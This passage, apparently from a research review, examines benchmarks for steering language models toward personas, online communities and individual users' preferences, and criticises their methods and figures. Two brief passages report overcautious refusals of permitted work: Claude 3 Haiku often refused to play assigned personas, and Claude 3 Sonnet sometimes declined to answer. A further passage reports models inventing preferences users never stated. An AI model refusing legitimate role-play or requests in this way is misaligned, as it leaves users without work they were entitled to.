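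Liu, Diab and Fried suspect that models overgeneralise from the demographic, so that the word "liberal" makes typically liberal statements more likely even if the prompt asks for the opposite. In line with this, the gap was wider for stances that divided the two groups more sharply. Of the 140 combinations of a model and a political stance, 101 showed a statistically significant difference between the two kinds of persona.

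The size of the gap varied a good deal between models. GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 100% to 83.5% in politics but lost nothing on gender. The 7-billion-parameter version of Tulu 2, an open model built on Llama 2, did worst, falling from 90.0% to 63.8% in politics. The gap was less than half as large in the 70-billion-parameter version. But in Llama-2-chat, Meta's chat version of Llama 2, the larger model did no better than the smaller one (gaps of 15.6 and 14.7 points), so scale alone doesn't reliably remove the problem.

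### Training method and the range of views

Six of the seven models started from Llama 2, so their training methods can be roughly compared. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to imitate sample answers, gave an average steerability of 81.1%. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, gave 87.8%, and RLHF gave 90.3%. The SFT and DPO models were versions of Tulu 2, but the RLHF models were Meta's Llama-2-chat, which was trained on different data, and this may explain some of RLHF's lead.

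In general, RLHF helped most with stances that are more common among liberals and women. When prompted to take the view that legal same-sex marriage is very good for society, the RLHF models scored 87.0% and the SFT models 71.6%. For the view that it is very bad, both groups scored 76.8%.

The more steerable models also produced more similar statements. Liu, Diab and Fried measured this by turning each statement into a vector that represents its meaning and averaging the distances between statements from the same prompt. This average, called semantic diversity, was 0.186 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 0.415 for the larger Llama-2-chat and 0.535 for the larger SFT model. They report a loss of diversity of up to 58.2%, though their published averages don't reproduce that exact number. GPT-3.5-Turbo is 65% lower than the larger SFT model and the larger Llama-2-chat is 22% lower, so the size of the loss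 depends heavily on which models are compared.

The steerability score doesn't measure this loss. Liberals who want a larger military might cite jobs at a local base, a threatened ally or a brother in the navy, but a model that wrote the same sentence about national security 50 times would still score 100%. That may be good enough for a writer who needs one line of dialogue, but a researcher simulating a population would in effect be sampling one person 50 times.

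One advantage of incongruous personas was that their statements exaggerated the features of the demographic less, with an average exaggeration score of 0.114 compared with 0.146 for congruous personas. This makes sense, since a model has less use for stock phrases when the opinion is rare. However, the statements were also slightly less semantically diverse, at 0.416 compared with 0.431.

### Do survey answers predict what a model will write?

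The same team put the original Pew questions to each model without a persona, to test whether its default opinions predicted which of two opposed stances it would be easier to steer towards. The model's answer matched the more steerable stance only 51.5% of the time, about what would be expected by chance. Across all models and stances, the survey answers accounted for less than 2% of the variation in steerability (R² = 0.018).

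A survey like OpinionsQA is therefore a poor way to find the stances that a model will write badly. However, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored close to 100% on most stances, which left very little variation for its survey answers to predict. The result also compares *default* survey answers with *steered* text, so it doesn't show that a model given a persona would choose one opinion in a survey and write another. The drop from self-description to open-ended text in *Psychological Steering in LLMs* is closer to evidence of that.

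Santurkar and colleagues had warned that opinions measured by multiple choice might not carry over to conversation. Liu, Diab and Fried also cite Röttger and colleagues (2024), who found that models respond to the same question differently when they can answer freely than when it is multiple choice.

### How far can one trust the judge?

All the steerability scores depend on GPT-4 labelling the statements correctly. As a check, crowdworkers labelled 1,200 statements, 100 for each of twelve stances. GPT-4's labels had an F1 score of 96.3% against theirs. F1 combines the share of GPT-4's positive labels that matched the crowdworkers' with the share of the crowdworkers' positive labels that GPT-4 matched. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.808.

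Kappa is more informative than F1 here, because a judge that always answers "requested stance" would have an F1 of about 95% if nine out of ten statements supported that stance. The overall kappa of 0.808 shows that GPT-4's answers depended on the text, but agreement varied widely between stances. For the stance that government should be larger and provide more services, kappa was only 0.425.

The annotators also disagreed with one another, with average pairwise kappa ranging from 0.061 to 0.594 depending on the stance. One statement favoured a route to citizenship for undocumented immigrants, but only after a rigorous background check and a large fine. GPT-4 took it as support for citizenship, while annotators thought it more likely to come from someone who wanted stronger enforcement. One would expect people who don't fit their group's stereotype to hold conditional opinions like this,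 so this kind of error could matter more for incongruous personas.

The team also excluded from the check statements marked as ambiguous and everything written by the two SFT models, whose statements sometimes strayed from the stance. Those two models have the lowest average scores, so the comparison of training methods depends partly on unchecked judgments. All the annotators lived in the United States and had voted in a presidential election, and readers elsewhere might interpret some statements differently.

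Finally, GPT-4 and the annotators judged only the stance. Nobody checked whether a statement sounded like something a liberal, or a woman, would say.

### Keeping up a role

*PersonaGym* (Samuel, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model sounds and behaves like its persona. GPT-4o wrote 200 short personas, such as a 36-year-old environmental lawyer from Australia. For each persona, it chose suitable settings from a list of 150, including weddings, hiking trails and hackathons, and wrote ten questions for each of five tasks, for a total of 10,000 questions. The tested model answers them under a system prompt that assigns it the persona and asks it to mirror that person's knowledge and abilities.

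Two LLM judges, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, score each answer from 1 to 5 and the test averages their scores. The judges work from a rubric that describes what each score requires. It also contains a sample answer for every score, which a language model has written for that persona and question. The *PersonaScore* is the average over the five tasks. A later version of the paper covers ten models, up to GPT-4.5:

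| Task | What the judges look for | Lowest and highest model average |
|---|---|---|
| Expected action | Does the persona do what one would expect in this setting? | 3.87 to 4.43 |
| Action justification | Does it explain an action in a way that fits the persona? | 2.47 to 4.57 |
| Linguistic habits | Do its jargon, tone and manner of speech fit? | 3.04 to 4.26 |
| Persona consistency | Does it keep to its stated traits when asked about them? | 3.47 to 4.81 |
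| Toxicity control | Does it stay inoffensive when provoked? | 4.18 to 4.96 |

Manner of speech was the hardest task, and only GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 averaged above 4 on it. Claude 3 Haiku had the lowest PersonaScore, 3.64. It refused to play its persona 8.5 times as often as the model with the next most refusals, often on the grounds that it was an AI without personal experience. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not have this problem and tied with GPT-4.5 for the highest score, 4.51.

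Samuel and colleagues conclude that larger and more capable models are not necessarily better at playing personas, since GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Llama-3-8B both scored 4.49 on a five-point scale. But eight of the ten models scored between 4.36 and 4.51, and scores this close may only mean that the judges could hardly tell the models apart.

Some evidence suggests that the judges were too lenient. In a scene with a 22-year-old writer from London, they gave three models 4.5, 4.5 and 4.0 for manner of speech, while human annotators gave the same answers 2.0, 2.0 and 3.0. Only one model had used any British expressions, and none wrote about art as one would expect a writer to. Overall, the judges ranked answers much as people did, with an average rank correlation of 0.75, though for one model the correlation on persona consistency was 0.40. This check covered only GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2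 models, not the newer models, whose scores were nearly identical.

Playing a role and expressing a stance are different skills. Suppose the retired farmer's persona includes strong support for a carbon tax. A model could sound convincingly like him but oppose the tax, or it could support the tax but sound like a policy brief. The steerability score penalises only the wrong stance. PersonaGym would probably detect the bland voice, but it would detect the wrong stance only if one of its questions raised the subject. PersonaGym's personas were also invented by a language model, which ran short of variety after about 200. PersonaGym has no survey data on which traits go together, so it can't show whether models do worse with unusual combinations.

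The toxicity task instead rewards a model for staying polite, even if the persona wouldn't. In *PsyAgent*, Meng and Chen (2026) trained small models to hold a personality. This made the models more consistent, but PersonaGym's toxicity scores rose for some of them and fell for others.

Newer tests try to address PersonaGym's weaknesses. *PersonaArena* (2026) places the tested model in a scene where another language model plays all the other characters. Three LLM judges score the result, and a fourth model is added if they disagree too much. *Beyond Recall* (Gulaya, 2026) compares the model's answers with a real person's words. The model gets material from the first half of an autobiography and has to predict how the author responds to situations in the second half. A real person's recorded response is a firmer standard than a judge's idea of how such a person might talk. However, Gulaya is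 testing his own personalisation method, so the results need independent confirmation.

### Newer models

All seven models in the incongruous-persona test date from 2023, and no one seems to have repeated the test on current frontier models. The 9.7-point gap therefore describes older models and may not hold for current ones. In 2025 and 2026, researchers studied related questions, mostly in small open models.

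*Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict the survey answers of personas built from Pew respondents, many of whom hold views unusual for their group. With only a prompt, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model averaged between 27% and 29% accuracy. On politics, each scored exactly 13.8%. The identical scores suggest that all three gave much the same answers regardless of the persona, which fits the researchers' view that prompted models often revert to generic answers. Their training method raised the averages to between 38% and 41%. These figures combine typical and atypical personas, so they don't measure the difference in accuracy between the two.

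In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer a personality questionnaire as 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each. The models that followed their personas most faithfully produced the most polarised populations. In Qwen3-32B, personas described as high and low on a trait differed by an average of 13.7 standard deviations. When a persona is described as extraverted, the model gives the most extraverted answers the questionnaire allows. Xiao and colleagues note that psychologists consider a difference of 2 "huge". That comparison is somewhat unfair, because if people were sorted by their own scores on a normally distributed trait, the top and bottom thirds would differ by about 4. But 13.7 is still far larger than any difference seen in people.

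Training for role-play reduced this exaggeration, but it could also make the answers more neutral. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained this way had an average difference of 4.1 standard deviations, down from 7.8, but it chose the neutral option for 83.7% of questionnaire answers.

However, the same study offers some evidence that models don't always sort people by stereotype. On 131 moral scenarios, a persona's political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in answers. Some models erred in the opposite way by hardly responding to the persona. On 17 of the scenarios, Qwen3-4B gave the same rating for all 1,144 personas. The study had also excluded 856 of its original 2,000 personas for being incomplete or inconsistent, which may have removed many of the unusual combinations that models handle poorly.

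*NepPlural* (2026) tests newer systems. It compares how well Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.6 Luna write as Nepali personas who put family or nation first and as personas closer to Western defaults. It uses "congruence" to mean that a persona fits the model's defaults, whereas Liu, Diab and Fried use the word for traits that fit each other. The study has 54 texts for each group of personas, so it could easily miss a gap of 10 points.

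The wording of the prompt also matters. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that models describe themselves in less stereotyped ways when the prompt suggests a demographic through a name instead of stating it outright, or when it presents the persona as an interview. Both changes helped in every model tested. The incongruous-persona prompts stated the demographic outright, so some of the gap might come from the label itself. A developer who wants the liberal with hawkish views could try describing how she votes and what she reads instead of using the word "liberal".

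## Can a model follow a community's norms or one user's preferences?

A persona with two traits leaves out most of a person. Researchers have also tried steering models with richer detail, toward either a community whose members have written thousands of comments about what they think or a single user with a long profile or message history.

### Pairs of opposed communities

*STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) takes its communities from Reddit, a discussion site with thousands of forums called subreddits. It uses 30 pairs of contrasting subreddits in 19 domains. Some pairs differ in values, such as r/atheism and r/Christianity, and others in taste, such as r/classicalmusic and r/electronicmusic.

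The team collected comments from 2024, sorted each pair's comments by topic, and kept up to 20 topics per pair on which both subreddits had at least 200 comments. That left 347 topics. For each one, GPT-4o read 50 comments from each subreddit and wrote three open questions and two multiple-choice questions with four options. It also predicted which answer members of each subreddit would choose. The prompt called the subreddits "r/A" and "r/B" so that GPT-4o would rely on the comments instead of prior knowledge of the subreddits. The team repeated this four times per topic with different comments.

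The open questions and their answers became 8,328 instruction-response pairs, which testers use as examples to steer a model. Another 3,285 pairs are used only for fine-tuning. The steered model is then tested on the multiple-choice questions. Chen and colleagues count 5,552 of these, but they seem to have counted each one twice, once per community, since eight questions on each of 347 topics make 2,776.

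The right answer is whatever GPT-4o chose for that community. As a check, four volunteers familiar with Reddit matched a sample of answers to subreddits and answered some of the multiple-choice questions. Their combined vote agreed well with GPT-4o's labels (Cohen's kappa of 0.815). The labels are therefore not arbitrary, but the volunteers had to know the subreddits without having to belong to them, so they may have confirmed an outsider's idea of each group.

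### One question with two right answers

Here is an invented question for r/linux and r/windows: what should you do with a laptop too old for the newest version of Windows? The options are (A) install Linux, (B) buy a new laptop, (C) keep the old version of Windows and (D) sell it. The right answer is A for r/linux and C for r/windows. The letters match an illustration in the paper, where a model answers B without steering, A after examples from r/linux and C after examples from r/windows.

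| Model | Answer for r/linux | Answer for r/windows | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | B | B | 0 of 2 |
| Always favours Linux | A | A | 1 of 2 |
| Follows the community | A | C | 2 of 2 |

An unsteered model isn't told which community it is answering for, so it can average at most 50% on questions where the two communities have different right answers. But Llama-3.3-70B scored 54.9% without steering. Some questions must therefore have the same right answer for both communities, and those can't show whether a model changes its answer to match the community.

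Chen and colleagues score each community separately, so the average also doesn't show how often a model answers a question correctly for both communities. A model that scores 65% could be right for both on as few as 30% of the questions, if it is right for exactly one on the other 70%.

### Scores for 13 models

The team steered the models with the name of the subreddit, with 12 instruction-response pairs on the same topic as the question, or with both. They also tried 12 pairs on other topics. These are the percentages of answers that matched GPT-4o's labels, where guessing would give about 25%:

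| Model | No steering | Examples on other topics | Subreddit name | Examples on the same topic | Name and same-topic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.9 | 58.2 | 60.7 | 64.3 | 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53.2 | 57.3 | 58.7 | 63.9 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 52.7 | 57.3 | 59.1 | 63.2 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 54.5 | 58.5 | 60.9 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.9 | 54.7 | 56.1 | 60.5 | 61.3 |
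| Qwen2.5-14B | 51.7 | 53.2 | 57.0 | 60.7 | 61.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54.3 | 53.6 | 62.0 | 60.2 | 59.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.3 | 48.7 | 52.0 | 57.5 | 58.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.5 | 45.5 | 47.5 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.0 | 46.6 | 51.1 | 64.2 | 55.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 52.9 | 32.3 | 56.3 | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42.1 | 31.9 | 33.0 | 34.0 | 36.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 31.6 | 26.1 | 31.4 | 30.6 | 31.1 |

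Two of the paper's averages for same-topic examples can't be right, given its breakdown by domain. The paper reports an average of 64.2% for Mistral-7B, whose highest domain score is 63.0%, and 43.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, whose lowest is 47.9%.

Steering raised the best score by about ten points, from 54.9% to 64.6%. Most models did better with examples than with a subreddit's name, but the two Claude models did best with the name alone, perhaps because they already knew a lot about the subreddits. Tripling the number of examples made almost no difference to the larger models. Chen and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-V3's low scores to training data that was mostly not in English. That alone probably wouldn't make a strong general model do little better than guessing, and a fault in reading its answers would produce the same pattern.

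The steering examples also overlap with the test. GPT-4o wrote them in the same batches as the multiple-choice questions, from the same comments, so some of them may come close to giving the answer away. This makes a score of 65% less impressive. A score that low despite the overlap may also mean that some labels are hard for anyone to recover. Chen and colleagues warn that labels from GPT-4o could favour models that resemble it, such as GPT-4o mini.

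The abstract compares the models' 65% with 81% accuracy for human experts. The human figure seems to be the kappa of 0.815, which measures agreement beyond chance, not accuracy. With two equally common answers, a kappa of 0.815 means about 91% agreement. The volunteers also chose between two options and pooled their votes, while each model chose alone among four. People may well be better at this task, but these numbers don't show by how much.

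Models did well on diet, religion and self-improvement, and badly on music and technology. Chen and colleagues suggest that ideologies are easier to recognise than tastes. On abortion, Qwen2.5-32B scored 81.2% and Llama-3.2-3B scored 28.1%, but that domain has only 32 question-answer pairs, so each is worth about three percentage points.

### Synthetic people from census records

A subreddit's comments show what a group tends to think. Testing whether a model can be steered towards one person requires knowing which answer that person would prefer. Real users won't come back to judge every new model, so Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) created 1,586 synthetic people for *PERSONA*.

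They began with individual records from a US Census Bureau survey, in which traits such as age and income occur together as they do in real people. They added personality scores from published distributions, and values and quirks from a list they compiled by hand. GPT-4 filled in details such as lifestyle and helped remove about 8.5% of the profiles because they contained contradictions.

The 3,868 questions come from PRISM, a dataset of real people's conversations with language models. For each synthetic person and question, GPT-4 writes an answer without seeing the person's profile, then rewrites it to suit them. The rewritten answer counts as the preferred one. With 200 questions per person, this gives 317,200 preference pairs.

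When GPT-4 played the person and chose between the two answers, it picked the rewritten one 96% of the time. Because GPT-4 had also written both answers, this figure mostly measures its agreement with itself. Castricato and colleagues therefore recruited 80 people and assigned four to each of 20 personas. GPT-4's choices agreed substantially with theirs, with kappas mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. But the participants were imitating the personas, not giving their own preferences. If people and GPT-4 share a stereotype of a retired farmer, their choices for him will agree even if real retired farmers would choose differently.

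To test a generator, the team gives it a profile and a question, and an LLM judge decides whether the answer needs revising to suit the person. Only about 5% of answers passed when the generator hadn't seen the profile. The most successful method was having the model summarise the relevant parts of the profile before answering, so part of the difficulty may be working out which of a person's traits matter for the question.

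### Users as mixtures of reward models

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, do without descriptions of people. They had eight strong language models answer each of 10,402 open-ended prompts, and ten trained reward models score every answer. Each simulated user is a different mixture of the ten. If reward model *b* gives answer *y* to prompt *x* the score RM*_b_*(*x*, *y*), user *i* gives it

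$$R_i(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{10} w_b^i \cdot \mathrm{RM}_b(x,y)$$

The weights *w* are random, never negative, and add up to 1 for each user. The right answer is the one with the highest total. An invented example with only two reward models shows how users come to disagree:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score from reward model A | 3 | 2 |
| Score from reward model B | 1 | 4 |
| User with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | **2.8** | 2.2 |
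| User with weights 0.2 and 0.8 | 1.4 | **3.6** |

Zollo and colleagues compared 1,000 such users with 1,000 written personas, which they put one at a time into the prompt of a single reward model. One answer won a majority of votes on close to 90% of prompts with the personas, but on only about half with the mixtures. The personas' uniform choices are to be expected from a reward model that never saw user profiles in training. Another reward model, or an LLM judge, might have responded more to the personas.

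The mixtures can't represent every taste either. If all ten reward models score a warm answer above a cool one, so does every mixture, and no simulated user will prefer the cool answer. This restriction matters in practice because the team chose reward models that did well on RewardBench, where one answer is supposed to be better for everybody.

To check the simulated users against real opinions, the team had them answer the survey questions that Santurkar and colleagues had used. Their answers matched the US population with a score of 0.839 out of 1, higher than any language model in the original study. But the score compares whole populations, so a varied group can match the spread of American opinion even if no member of it resembles an actual American. Zollo and colleagues claim only that their users are varied enough for developing personalisation methods, not that they are realistic.

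In one experiment, Llama-3-8B received up to five of a user's past choices before a new question. It did best when given only the user's favourite answers. But even the user's *least* favourite answers, mislabelled as favourites, worked better than no examples. Stronger models had written the answers, so Llama could improve by imitating their quality without learning anything about the user.

### Preferences from earlier in a conversation

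In *PERSONA*, the model gets a profile alongside the question. In an ordinary chat, the user may have mentioned a preference an hour earlier and not repeated it. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents PrefEval, which tests whether a model still acts on such a preference.

PrefEval pairs each of 1,000 user preferences with a later question, across 20 everyday topics. The team wrote the pairs with help from language models so that a generic answer would probably go against the preference. For example, a user says they dislike jazz and later asks what to do in New Orleans. Each preference comes in three forms: a direct statement, a choice between options the assistant has suggested, and a passing remark in a longer conversation. Between the preference and the question, the team inserts unrelated exchanges from real chat logs, up to about 100,000 tokens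 (the word fragments that models process).

An answer counts as correct if it is helpful and doesn't violate the preference. Claude 3 Sonnet judges this, and the team found errors in 5% of 200 judgments they checked by hand. They also tested a reminder, a sentence before the answer telling the model to consider the user's earlier preferences. These are the results for direct statements on the topic of restaurants while travelling:

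| Model | 10 turns, no reminder | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns, no reminder | 300 turns, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

In a short conversation, Gemini could follow the preference when reminded of it but rarely did so otherwise. After 300 turns, the reminder no longer helped. Only o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, still did well with a reminder. A low score can mean that a model has lost track of the preference or that it doesn't apply it without a reminder, and only the test with a reminder can distinguish the two.

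PrefEval also has a multiple-choice version, in which the model is asked to pick the one option out of four that fits the user's preference. After about 3,000 tokens, six older models scored between 42% and 74% on it without a separate reminder, although most models scored below 10% when they had to write an answer. Being asked for the option that fits the preference works as a reminder.

As a side effect, reminders and similar prompts made models more likely to invent preferences the user had never expressed. With these prompts, Claude 3 Sonnet also often declined to answer, citing a lack of information about the user. Mentioning several preferences, even conflicting ones, made models more likely to follow the original one, perhaps because this drew more attention to preferences in general.

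The preferences and questions are invented, but this matters less here than in *PERSONA*. If a user has said they dislike jazz, nobody has to guess what they think of a jazz club. It is still unclear how often real users ask questions for which the obvious answer conflicts with a preference they have stated.

These results come from models released in 2023 and 2024. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) examines long conversations with newer models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, using inputs of about 147,000 tokens. A reminder lengthened DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average output from 638 to 931 tokens but barely changed GPT-5 mini's, so models still respond differently to the same reminder.

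### Sounding like a person and predicting one

A model could remember everything a man has said about himself, and imitate his voice well enough to score high on PersonaGym, and still be unable to predict whether he would accept a job abroad. Gulaya's *Beyond Recall* treats this kind of prediction as a separate skill. In its test, a model predicts the second half of an autobiography from the first. The test covers 14 authors, and five LLM judges rate each prediction from 1 to 5 against what the author wrote.

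He gave models different kinds of information about the author, including extracted facts, the source text and a description, about 7,000 tokens long, of how the author tends to reason. The description provided most of the benefit of the source text, which was 80,000 to 400,000 tokens long. It helped most with questions that required interpreting the author's outlook, and sometimes made answers worse when the question only required recalling a fact. A memory system that does well on tests of recall may therefore still predict its user's decisions poorly.

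However, authors choose what to tell and how to explain themselves afterwards. Models may also have read these public-domain books in training, and the description helped less with authors the model already knew well.

### Users from activity logs

A record of a real user contains only what that person did or wrote on particular occasions, so it can't show whether they would have liked a paragraph that a model has just produced. A synthetic user can judge any new answer. With recorded users, testers must either have a judge compare the paragraph with the record, as Gulaya does, or ask the model to predict a recorded choice.

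*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses social-media activity to test whether a model can follow one user's preferences. It covers 200 users and more than a million events, such as likes, saves and skipped posts, over 30 days. In one task, the model is given a user's history up to a certain moment and ranks 16 posts. The right answer is a post the user engaged with soon afterwards, so no judge has to guess the user's taste.

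Even these users are composites. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset pools the activity of about ten people with similar interests and draws each user's events from the pool. A user's history and next choice can therefore come from different people, which limits how well any model could predict the choice. The events contain little more than hashtags, times and reactions. GPT-5.5 added names, careers, personalities and private messages, and kept a preference only if enough events supported it. When the benchmark tests written replies instead of rankings, LLM judges assess the replies against this partly invented profile.

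Jiang and colleagues tested recent systems, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. They conclude that current agents solve only a limited part of the benchmark, and that ranking posts and taking useful action unprompted are especially hard.

They also test for *over-personalisation*, where a model uses true information about the user at the wrong time. For example, a model shouldn't mention the user's interest in cosmetic surgery when asked to recommend a hotel. PrefEval would hardly detect this, since the preference matters in all its questions. In *PersonaMem-v3*, adding a memory module made over-personalisation worse in some models and better in others.

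## Do reward models take the user into account?

Ghate and colleagues' EVALUESTEER gives a reward model a user profile and two answers that differ in values, style or both, and the model has to pick the one that fits the user. The full profile combines style preferences with about 200 statements about the user's values, most of which have no bearing on the choice. Even the best reward models were less than 75% accurate with this profile. In the *oracle setting*, where they saw only the preferences that decided the pair, the best were over 99% accurate. That gap of about 25 points could come from a general weakness of reward models or from the benchmark's design. Other researchers have tested reward models with one-sentence criteria, attribute scores, past choices and specially written questions.

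### Pairs that reverse with the context

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) note in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* that human annotators agree only about 65% of the time on which of two answers is better. They attribute much of the disagreement to missing information. The better answer to a medical question, for example, may depend on whether a doctor is asking. They therefore split the judgment into two steps, first settling on a context and then choosing the better answer in that context.

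A reward model can go wrong at either step. Let Δ*_c_* be the true lead of answer 1 over answer 2 in the true context *c*. A hat marks the model's estimate, and *ĉ* is the context the model assumes. Then

$$|\Delta_c - \hat{\Delta}_{\hat{c}}| \;\le\; |\Delta_c - \hat{\Delta}_c| + |\hat{\Delta}_c - \hat{\Delta}_{\hat{c}}|$$

Suppose the true lead is 2. The model would estimate 1.5 if it were given the right context, but it assumes the wrong one and estimates −1. Its error is 3, of which 0.5 comes from poor judgment and 2.5 from the wrong context.

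The team supplied the context so that the test would measure only judgment. GPT-4 Turbo took a prompt from an existing dataset and wrote two criteria that reasonable people might apply to it, then two good answers, one better by each criterion. The criteria had to be unrelated, not opposites, and couldn't be about anything as superficial as the level of detail. For each criterion, GPT-4 Turbo also wrote a scenario of up to 100 words that implied the criterion without stating it. After filtering, the team had 10,167 sets for training and 1,000 for testing.

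One prompt is a request for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. Answer A covers vitamin C and the Canadian origins of Hawaiian pizza, while answer B covers sales and supply chains. A is correct if the criterion is nutritional facts and history, and B is correct if it is the effect on the food industry. In the scenarios, the essay is for a student's nutrition project or a business competition. Without context, all nine models scored between 49% and 53%, close to guessing. The researchers judged 100 samples of each kind without seeing the labels, and agreed with 97% of the labels for criteria and 95% for scenarios.

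They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reward model, built on Mistral, with about 20,000 of the reversing samples and 13,000 ordinary ones. These are the percentages of correct choices with four kinds of context:

| Model | Criterion | Scenario | User profile | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model, 7B | 86.7 | 74.9 | 70.7 | 67.9 |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 98.5 | 96.2 | 80.3 | 78.7 |
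| Llama 3 Instruct, 8B | 85.0 | 74.5 | 75.9 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70B | 92.5 | 81.1 | 79.6 | 68.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1 | 74.8 | 73.8 | 64.0 |

The fine-tuned model had trained on this kind of criteria and scenarios, which gives it an advantage in those two columns. The last column is a fairer comparison because its pairs come from another team's dataset. The small model still beat Llama 3 70B there by ten points. Its lead over GPT-4 Turbo is less impressive than it looks because GPT-4 Turbo had to give each answer a separate score, and the team broke its ties at random. For the Llama models, the team averaged over the probabilities of all possible scores, which rarely produces a tie.

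GPT-4 Turbo wrote five one-paragraph user profiles, then labeled which answer each user would prefer. Every model did worse with a profile than with a criterion. Pitis and colleagues see a trade-off, since a broad context applies to many questions but gives less information about each one. Some of the drop may also come from the labels, because a profile may not show whether the user would rather read about vitamins or sales. EVALUESTEER is stronger evidence that models do worse with broad context, because its labels stay the same whether the model sees the whole profile or only the relevant part.

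The team also found that models sometimes ignore a context altogether. They took human choices from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models, and told the reward models to rate poor answers higher. A model that follows this instruction should disagree with the users most of the time. The original Mistral model still agreed with them in 64.8% of cases and the fine-tuned one in 51.8%. The larger models followed the instruction more often, with Llama 3 70B agreeing with the users in 35.2% of cases and GPT-4 Turbo in 39.3%.

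### Was EVALUESTEER the first test of its kind?

Ghate and colleagues' claim that "previous alignment literature has not considered the steerability of preference-ranking models" is wrong if taken literally. Pitis and colleagues published their test the year before and list steerability among the benefits of their approach.

Unlike the tests by Pitis and colleagues, EVALUESTEER varies a user's values and style preferences separately, and it takes the values from a worldwide survey. The reversing pairs used by Pitis and colleagues draw on a mixed list of about 40 kinds of criteria, from ethical considerations to humour, and the results don't distinguish values from style. The pairs also don't set a user's values against the same user's taste in style.

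### Choosing by a profile of attributes

Adams and colleagues made two steerable benchmarks from answers that people had already labelled. The Moral Integrity Corpus contains morally subjective questions from Reddit and chatbots' replies to them. Three crowdworkers annotated each reply with a moral rule of thumb, such as "it is bad to lie". They also recorded whether the reply agrees with the rule and which of six moral foundations the rule concerns: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority or sanctity.

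For each foundation, a reply gets one number per worker, which is +1 if the worker's rule concerns that foundation and the reply agrees with the rule, −1 if the rule concerns it and the reply disagrees, and 0 otherwise. The team adds the three numbers and rescales the sum from between −3 and 3 to between 0 and 1. If a reply agrees with two workers' rules about care, and the third worker's rule concerns only loyalty, its care score is (2 + 3)/6, or 0.83. The other dataset, HelpSteer2, has two answers per prompt and human ratings of their helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, so the team only had to rescale the ratings.

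The user profile here is a list of desired scores, such as high care and low authority. The correct answer is the one whose human labels are closest to that list. Six moral foundations with seven possible scores each give 7⁶ = 117,649 full profiles, and HelpSteer2 has 5⁵ = 3,125. For the slower methods, the team drew random samples of 60 and 50 profiles, some of which specified only one or two attributes.

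Their own method, *few-shot comparative regression*, never asks the language model which answer to choose:

1. For one attribute, a program finds five labelled training questions that resemble the new question and between them include every possible score.
2. The language model reads these examples, a definition of the attribute and all the candidate answers. For each answer it writes a reason and then a score.
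3. The process repeats for every attribute in the profile. In the more accurate version, the model scores each attribute five times and the program averages the results.
4. The program calculates the straight-line distance between each answer's scores and the profile, and picks the closest answer.

A profile might set care at 1 and authority at 0. Suppose the language model scores answer A 0.9 for care and 0.8 for authority, and answer B 0.6 for care and 0.1 for authority. A's distance from the profile is √(0.1² + 0.8²), about 0.81, and B's is √(0.4² + 0.1²), about 0.41. The program picks B because it is closer, although A shows more care. Because the scores don't depend on the profile, the program can reuse them for the next user without running the language model again.

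Describing the profile in the prompt and letting the model choose was less accurate. These are the percentages of correct choices on the sampled profiles, where guessing gives about 50%:

| Method | Moral questions, Llama 3B | Moral questions, Llama 70B | HelpSteer2, Llama 3B | HelpSteer2, Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile in the prompt | 55.1 | 54.8 | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| Comparative regression | 58.1 | 58.9 | 59.0 | 68.4 |

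When the profile was in the prompt, accuracy fell as the profile grew longer, and on HelpSteer2 it was no better than chance once all five attributes were included. Adding examples of correct choices to the prompt didn't help. Reward models have similar difficulty with full profiles in EVALUESTEER, but those profiles contain irrelevant details that the model has to filter out, while every attribute in this test counts towards the answer.

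Most of the scores are low even with the better method. On the moral questions, a much larger model scored almost no better. One possible reason is noise in the labels, since a reply's score depends on which rule each of the three workers happened to think of.

Two ordinary reward models that were given no profile did no better than chance on average, but on HelpSteer2 they matched the profile with every attribute at its maximum far more often than the one with every attribute at its minimum. Language models that had the profile in their prompt also did poorly on the minimum profile. That is hardly a defect, because an answer that fits it is unhelpful, wrong and incoherent. Of the attributes, only complexity and verbosity are matters of taste, where real users are likely to want opposite things.

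### Reversing what the user chose before

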